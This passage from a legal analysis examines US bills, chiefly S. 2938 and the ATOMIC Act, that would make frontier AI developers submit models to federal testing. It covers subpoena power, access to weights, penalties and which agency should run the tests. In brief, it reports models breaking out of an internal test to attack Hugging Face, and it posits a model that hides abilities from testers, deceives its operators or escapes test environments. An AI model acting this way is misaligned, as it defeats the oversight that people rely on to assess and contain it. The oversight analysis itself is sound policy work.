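Funding would not impose obligations on a developer, but a new duty for the Secretary might do so indirectly, through the subpoena power in section 7255. That power is tied to the Organization Act, so whether it covers a new programme depends largely on where Congress puts the programme. H.R. 9671 would have placed its programme in the defense law that contains the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, and the GENESIS Act does not amend any existing statute.

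Manchin's bill, as introduced, would have amended the Organization Act to create an Office of Critical and Emerging Technology. The office would have assessed gaps in national security related to new technologies, helped the department respond to "technological surprise", and informed policy on risks such as "inadvertent or deliberate misuses of technology".

If that section had become law, a subpoena for a developer's safety test results would have had a much better chance in court. Government lawyers could have argued that the office needed the results to study misuse, citing *Exxon*, in which the oil companies' records served a study that Congress had ordered. The bill's list of risks would have helped too, because it treated deception and autonomous behavior as part of the department's work. The developer would have pointed out that the bill directed the office to use the department's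 own laboratories and coordinate with industry, and directed the Secretary to seek partnerships, which suggests that Congress expected companies to cooperate by choice. A judge could reasonably have decided either way, and a government win would have given the department only documents.

New rules would be harder to justify than a subpoena. Section 7254 allows only procedural and administrative rules, so the Secretary could decide how companies apply to use a testbed but could not require them to use it.

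Writing the program into law could also weaken the department's claim that it can compel AI companies to act. If Congress passed a detailed program of voluntary partnerships, a court might infer that it had considered how the department should deal with these companies and had decided against compulsion. A mandatory order from the President or the Secretary would then be closer to the category in Justice Jackson's *Youngstown* concurrence where presidential power is weakest.

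### Protection from a new President

A President cannot repeal a statutory programme by executive order. When President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, he ended the department's duty under it to develop tests for AI risks. If Manchin's bill had passed, the Energy Secretary would still have had to evaluate AI risks. CAISI has no such protection because, as FedScoop reported, Congress has never formally authorized it. The Commerce Secretary renamed it in June 2025 without asking Congress.

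Writing a programme into law gives it only limited protection. A President could still request very little money for it, and a Secretary who disliked it could meet the duty to "establish" it with a small office and a thin annual report. Courts are reluctant to supervise the quality of a research programme, and few outsiders could show the injury needed to sue over one. The center in H.R. 9363 would also close after five years unless Congress renewed it.

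## Bills to make AI developers submit to federal testing

Two bills before Congress would require frontier AI developers to let the Energy Department test their models. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the first, S. 2938, on September 29, 2025. It covers almost every serious risk from AI and would bar developers that don't take part in the testing from releasing their models. The second, the ATOMIC Act of July 2026, covers only nuclear risks. Neither has become law, and several newer bills would give similar roles to other parts of the government.

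### Which models S. 2938 covers

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) applies to any AI system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The Commerce Department used the same figure in its proposed reporting rule in 2024, when almost no model exceeded it. By August 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had probably all trained models with that much computing, according to Deseret News (2026).

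The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it, which normally also needs the President's signature. Changing the definition would therefore be about as hard as passing a new law. This requirement stops a Secretary from extending the programme to small companies, but it also makes the threshold difficult to update. As training methods improve, developers will be able to build equally capable models with fewer operations, and some of those models will fall below the threshold.

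The bill's definition of a developer covers anyone who designs, produces, owns or "substantially modifies" an advanced system for use in interstate or foreign commerce, with no exception for small organizations. A university group that retrained a large open model for medical research and shared the result might have to join the same programme as OpenAI. A company becomes a covered developer, with a duty to join, by "taking steps to initiate a training run", perhaps months before it has a finished model to test.

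### What a developer would have to hand over

Under section 4, each developer must participate in the programme and give the Secretary, on request, any materials "necessary to carry out the program". These may include the model's code, its training data, its weights and details of its design. The list also includes an "interface engine", probably a slip for "inference engine", the software that runs a model.

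The power to demand model weights may be the most significant part of the bill, because no existing statute clearly gives it to the department. A laboratory with the weights could remove a model's safeguards and retrain it to see what a determined enemy might get from it.

Developers could still dispute what is "necessary". If testers could use the company's interface to measure how well a model answers questions about pathogens, the company might offer that access and withhold its weights. The Secretary would have a stronger claim to the weights for a test that involved removing safeguards.

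The bill has no rules on how the laboratories would protect what they received. Federal employees who leak confidential business information can go to prison under the Trade Secrets Act. But most laboratory staff work for contractors, so the department would have to use its contracts to bind them to confidentiality.

The laboratories would test for the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents". These include loss of control, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary or terrorist group, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming behavior", meaning a system's attempts to deceive its designers or operators. Some of the definitions are very broad. Loss of control covers any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, which would include a customer service chatbot that gives long answers when told to be brief. This breadth does little harm, because the bill uses the definition to choose what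 to test for and does not punish anyone for an incident. But the list also includes "significant erosion" of civil liberties, economic competition and labor markets, which physicists have no obvious way to test for in a model.

### Release depends on taking part

Section 4(b) forbids anyone to deploy an advanced system unless that person is "in compliance with subsection (a)", which requires developers to participate and supply materials. The bill sets no standard for the model itself to meet. FedScoop made it sound as if models had to pass a test, writing that systems would be "sidelined" until developers showed that their products complied with the programme. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* was more accurate, explaining that a developer could not release a model unless the developer was complying.

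The department would send each developer a formal report on the risks it found and would draw up "recommended" containment measures, which the developer could ignore. Even if a laboratory reported that a model had helped its testers design a dangerous pathogen, the developer could release the model the next day, provided it had supplied everything the Secretary requested.

Hawley and Blumenthal left the question of approval to a later Congress. Within 360 days, the Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, including certification procedures and licensing requirements, and update the plan every year. The programme would also develop options for dealing with artificial superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". These provisions make it harder to read a licensing power into the rest of the bill, because the Secretary would not need to recommend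 a power the department already had.

The bill is less clear about timing, because it does not define "participate" or limit how long a test may take. The Secretary could decide that a developer has not participated until the test is over, and could then delay a release by testing slowly or requesting more documents. A judge might accept that reading of "participate", since a company that leaves halfway through a test has hardly taken part in it. But a developer that had answered every request could argue that a test with no end date amounts to refusing approval, which the bill does not authorize the Secretary to do.

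The ban on deployment and the testing programme would also cover different periods. The ban would apply from the day the bill became law, but the Secretary would have 90 days to set up the programme, so developers might at first have nothing to join. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, but the ban has no end date. A court would almost certainly decide that the ban applies only while the programme is running, because otherwise Congress would have unintentionally outlawed every large model. The bill also has no exception for models already on the market, so their developers would have to join to keep selling them.

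### Internal use, inspections and fines

S. 2938 defines deploying a model as providing access to it "outside the custody of the developer". A company that refused to join the programme could therefore still run a model for its own staff without violating the ban. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) described an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI models broke out of an internal test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had not yet released one of the models involved, so the ban would not have covered that model.

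The separate duty in S. 2938 to participate in testing might cover models that a developer uses only internally. It applies to models built "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", and a developer could object that a model built for its own staff is not for use in commerce. The government could answer that a company uses the model in commerce when it uses it to write software for customers across the country. Even if the government won, it could only fine the company for not participating. The bill gives nobody the power to stop a training run or shut down an internal model.

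A company that sells access through a website might argue that its model never leaves its custody. A court would probably reject that argument, because accepting it would limit the ban mainly to companies that publish or sell weights. The definition may also be too broad, since it seems to include letting an independent evaluator try a model. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a House bill from July 2026, avoids this problem by excluding access that a developer gives a third party mainly to develop or evaluate the model.

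S. 2938 does not let officials enter offices or data centers, and it grants no subpoena power. The Secretary's existing subpoena power covers functions under the Department of Energy Organization Act, which the bill would not amend. If a company denied having trained a model above the threshold, officials would have to rely on whistleblowers, public statements or another agency's information, such as answers to a Commerce Department survey.

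A violation would cost at least $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, that minimum is less than 1% of revenue and probably would not stop it from treating fines as a business expense, although Biometric Update described the penalty as enough to deter even the largest companies from doing so. However, the bill sets no maximum, and a judge could impose more.

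The daily fine is least effective against a developer that publishes its weights. A company could publish them on Monday and join the programme on Tuesday. The government might argue that the violation continued for as long as people could download the model. The company would reply that it had released the model once and was now cooperating, so it owed the minimum fine for one day.

The bill also does not specify who would impose the fine, whether the developer would get a warning first, or whether an honest mistake would count as a violation. Congress often uses the words "shall be fined" for crimes, which prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt, but the bill does not call the violation a crime. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, was more specific in S. 5061, a July 2026 bill on government access to models. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory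 Access* (2026), the Attorney General would have to notify a developer and give it seven days to comply before taking action.

### The ATOMIC Act

Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), H.R. 9965, on July 27, 2026. It would direct NNSA, through the Secretary of Energy, to establish an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation Program. Much of the program's design resembles that of S. 2938, including the figure of 10^26 operations, tests of whether people can bypass a model's safeguards, work on containment, and the seven-year duration.

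The laboratories would look only for "AI nuclear incidents". Deseret News listed five kinds:

- a model gives help that someone could use to unlawfully develop or acquire a nuclear weapon or nuclear material
- a model generates Restricted Data
- someone loses control of nuclear weapons, material or facilities
- a foreign adversary or terrorist organization gains unauthorized access to the system or interferes with it
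- a model schemes in a way that relates to nuclear weapons, material, facilities or stockpiles.

The computing threshold is almost certainly 10^26 operations in total during training, as in S. 2938, although the newspaper gave it as 10^26 operations per second. A machine that fast would be a million times as fast as the smallest cluster that President Biden's 2023 order required companies to report.

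Accounts also differ on which developers the bill covers. The sponsors' announcement, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026), limits it to the largest developers, with a threshold of $2 billion invested in AI over five years. Deseret News reported that a developer could qualify through either that investment or an enormous amount of computing. The two tests more likely apply together, so that the computing figure defines an advanced model and the investment figure identifies the companies that must submit one for testing. That reading fits the sponsors' statement that the bill applies "only" to the largest developers, and S. 2938 also defines models and developers separately.

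The difference matters because meeting the computing test costs much less than meeting the investment test. On Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours if the chips run at 40% of their top speed. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $140 million, less than a tenth of the investment figure. If either test were enough, the bill would cover many more companies than its sponsors have suggested.

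Andrew Caprio, a legislative assistant to Maloy, told Deseret News that testing the largest developers would effectively test smaller ones too, because many smaller companies train their models on answers from existing models. This argument is only partly convincing, because a model trained that way may not inherit the original's safeguards, and the smaller developer may add technical data of its own. A laboratory could not safely assume that both models had the same nuclear knowledge.

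The sponsors' announcement says covered developers "would provide the secure access and technical information necessary for meaningful evaluations". That describes a duty, but the announcement does not mention weights, and testers can have secure access to a model that stays on its developer's computers. The announcement says trade secrets would be protected, a promise that S. 2938 does not make. The announcement does not mention a penalty for refusing or a ban on releasing an untested model, although Deseret News said the tests would take place before public release.

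The bill's supporters disagree on how strict it is. Jacobs called its measures "common-sense guardrails", while Caprio said the bill was "not putting guardrails" on AI and described a "relationship with large developers". If Congress created a duty without a penalty, the government would probably need a court order to enforce it.

Even that would be a change from the department's present position, because NNSA's testing would extend to large developers that had not volunteered.

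| | S. 2938 | ATOMIC Act (H.R. 9965) |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the programme | The Energy Secretary | NNSA, through the Energy Secretary |
| Models | More than 10^26 operations in training | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| Developers | Anyone who makes, owns or substantially modifies such a model for use in commerce | Developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years, according to the sponsors |
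| Risks | Loss of control, weapons, infrastructure, deception, civil liberties, competition and labor markets | Nuclear risks only |
| What developers provide | Code, training data, weights and other necessary materials, on request | "Secure access and technical information" |
| Effect on release | Developers must take part before they release a model | No ban in the sponsors' announcement |
| Penalty | At least $1 million a day | None in the sponsors' announcement |
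| Reports to Congress | A plan within 360 days, with yearly updates | A report within one year, with yearly updates |
| Length | Seven years | Seven years |

### One developer under both bills

Suppose a developer has invested $3 billion in AI and is about to release a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. The developer offers the Department of Energy access through its own interface but refuses to hand over the model's weights.

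If a company refused to hand over a model's weights under S. 2938, the Secretary could reply that the laboratories need them to test the model without its safeguards. If the company still refused and released the model, it would violate both the duty to supply materials and the ban on deployment. Penalties for 90 days of sales would total at least $90 million, or $180 million if a court counted the two violations separately.

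Suppose the company submits to testing, and the laboratories find that the model can break into a simulated hospital network, hides some of its abilities from testers, and correctly explains a step in weapon design that no published source gets right. The department could include these findings in its report to the company, but nothing in S. 2938 would then prevent the company from releasing the model.

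Under the ATOMIC Act, the company's original offer of interface access might have been enough. NNSA would run only the nuclear tests, so it would find the weapon design problem and possibly miss the other two. As the sponsors describe it, the Act would not stop the release either. But under either bill, the department could ask the Attorney General to seek an injunction under the Atomic Energy Act based on the weapon design finding, though it could only report the other two problems.

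If the company had invested $1 billion instead of $3 billion, S. 2938 would still cover it and the ATOMIC Act probably would not.

### Where the bills stand

S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee and was still there in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Its contents may return in other legislation. A 2026 draft from the office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn (R-Tenn.) has sections headed "Obligation to participate; enforcement and penalties" and "Advanced artificial intelligence evaluation program", which closely match the two main sections of S. 2938.

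The ATOMIC Act went to the House Science Committee, as ExchangeMonitor reported. A month earlier, that committee had unanimously approved H.R. 9363, which would put a Commerce Department center in charge of voluntary testing. Both bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

### Bills that would choose another agency

Several lawmakers want to give federal power over frontier models to an agency other than the Energy Department. The FRONTIER Act, written by Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, would give it to the Commerce Department. An earlier draft, described in the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Obernolte's office, would have written CAISI into law and had it license private auditors to check developers. Each violation would have cost $1 million, according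 to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

The FRONTIER Act would create a public registry of large frontier developers and require them to tell the Commerce Department who owns them, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Developers would have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, down from 15 days in the earlier draft. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that in late August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia was pushing for a committee vote in September and for new language on keeping models contained.

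The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, would write the rules. A company that lacked a kill switch could owe up to $2 million a day, and one that disobeyed a shutdown order up to $20 million. Homeland Security would consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

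This bill would fill two of the gaps in S. 2938, because it would let officials act on dangers they find and could apply to a model before release. Moran has also sponsored a bill that would require developers to report dangerous behavior and security failures to the Commerce Secretary within seven days, with penalties of up to $2 million per violation (PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act*).

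Warner's S. 5061 would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. The agency would not have to approve the model, and developers could ignore its advice, much as they could under S. 2938. A developer that failed to provide access would owe at least $100,000 a day. An Artificial Intelligence Risk Board based at NIST would develop the tests for determining which models the law covers. Under the draft in Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026), NIST, CISA, the NSA and the Treasury would choose some of the board's members.

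The same package includes S. 5054, which would have large data centers report their electricity and water use to the Energy Department and the Environmental Protection Agency. Warner would have the NSA, rather than the Energy Department, examine the models.

Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published an AI safety framework on October 7, 2026 that gives NIST the main role. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported that NIST would set safety standards and that government and private testers would check models continuously. Cantwell has not turned the framework into a bill or settled how to enforce it. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, has suggested a role for "independent judges" of AI safety.

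S. 2938's referral to the Senate Commerce Committee is a problem for the bill. The committee oversees NIST, and neither of its leaders has proposed an AI plan centered on the Energy Department.

### The case for the Energy Department

For some tests, the national laboratories have almost no substitute, because their scientists have the clearances needed to judge whether a model's answer about weapon design is right. Maloy made this argument for the ATOMIC Act. An aide to Cantwell's committee accepted part of it, telling Roll Call that tests involving nuclear or biological weapons might need national security expertise.

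The argument is strongest for nuclear weapons, because the laboratories have a near-monopoly on bomb design, and weaker for other risks. The laboratories do biological research, but they have no such dominance in that field. The NSA also works in secret and knows more than they do about cyberattacks. The aide thought private testers might have the expertise to find out whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments.

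Secrecy can also hurt the developer, whose engineers may lack the clearances needed to learn which answers worried the testers. S. 2938 would give developers a clear report on classified test results, but it does not specify how officials would remove the secrets from it. King & Spalding noted that Warner's bill also does not specify how companies would take part in a classified review, so choosing the NSA would not solve this problem.

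Supporters also point to the department's supercomputers. An agency that receives a model's weights needs computers to run them, and it may want to run thousands of tests or retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities. But running a single copy of a frontier model does not require one of the world's fastest machines. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about two terabytes, which would fit in the memory of 25 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each, before allowing for working space. Another agency could buy or rent that much equipment. A more unusual advantage is that the department's laboratories already run large computers on classified networks, where testers can examine a model without connecting it to the internet.

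The department also has some useful experience as a regulator. Its staff review the safety of privately built reactors, and its laboratories have experience protecting the secrets of competing companies. NIST has long worked on technical standards, but its AI testing depends on agreements with developers, and H.R. 9363 would expressly deny its new center any enforcement power.

### The case against it

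The Energy Department has never regulated software companies. The businesses it supervises most closely are its own contractors and the reactor companies that have chosen to work with it. These businesses depend on the department for money, land or permission to operate, whereas a frontier AI developer may need none of these. To enforce S. 2938, the department would need investigators who could find an unreported training run and lawyers who could defend a ban on a valuable product. The bill gives the department 90 days to set up the programme and provides no money for it.

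Supporters can fairly reply that no federal agency has regulated frontier models for long. The Commerce Department comes closest, because it has surveyed developers under the Defense Production Act and used export controls against Anthropic. Homeland Security would have to learn to decide when to shut down a model, just as the Energy Department would have to learn to run its testing programme. Inexperience with software companies would matter less if Congress wanted only tests and reports, but S. 2938 also bans developers from releasing models unless they take part.

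The department's enthusiasm for AI is a more serious objection. It runs the Genesis Mission, whose partners include the companies it would have to investigate, and it wants their models for its own scientists. Darío Gil, who leads the mission, has called for a "much more proactive" government posture towards AI, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. He described a record 5,000 proposals for the programme, about two and a half times as many as the department's next largest solicitation attracted. An official whose success depends on those partnerships might hesitate to accuse a partner of hiding a dangerous model.

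Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission partly because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Putting AI testing in the Department of Energy, which runs the Genesis Mission, would likewise make one agency responsible for both promoting AI and testing its safety.

But Commerce would have a similar conflict, since its job includes helping American companies sell abroad. The NSA also has reasons to want powerful models for its own work. Congress could reduce the problem at the Energy Department by giving the testers a separate budget and a director whom the Secretary could not easily remove. FERC already operates as an independent regulator inside the department, though the President still appoints its commissioners. S. 2938 contains no such protection, and it makes the Secretary responsible for both running the testing programme and advising Congress on permanent rules.

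Another problem is that NNSA's remit is narrow. Its first statutory mission, reprinted in FedLexGraph's *National Nuclear Security Administration*, is to strengthen national security "through the military application of nuclear energy". According to AGORA, NNSA's AI research money may support only its nuclear security missions. That limit suits the ATOMIC Act well but would be awkward for S. 2938, which also covers cyberattacks, loss of control and labor markets. However, S. 2938 gives the programme to the Secretary, who could use civilian laboratories for much of the work.

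Congress could also let one agency compel the testing and have the weapons laboratories carry it out. Commerce or Homeland Security could order a developer to provide a model, then pay the laboratories to test it for nuclear risks, because their scientists would know whether the model's answers were right. Congress would have to give the laboratories a deadline. Otherwise, the agency responsible for the decision could wait months for results from scientists it did not control.
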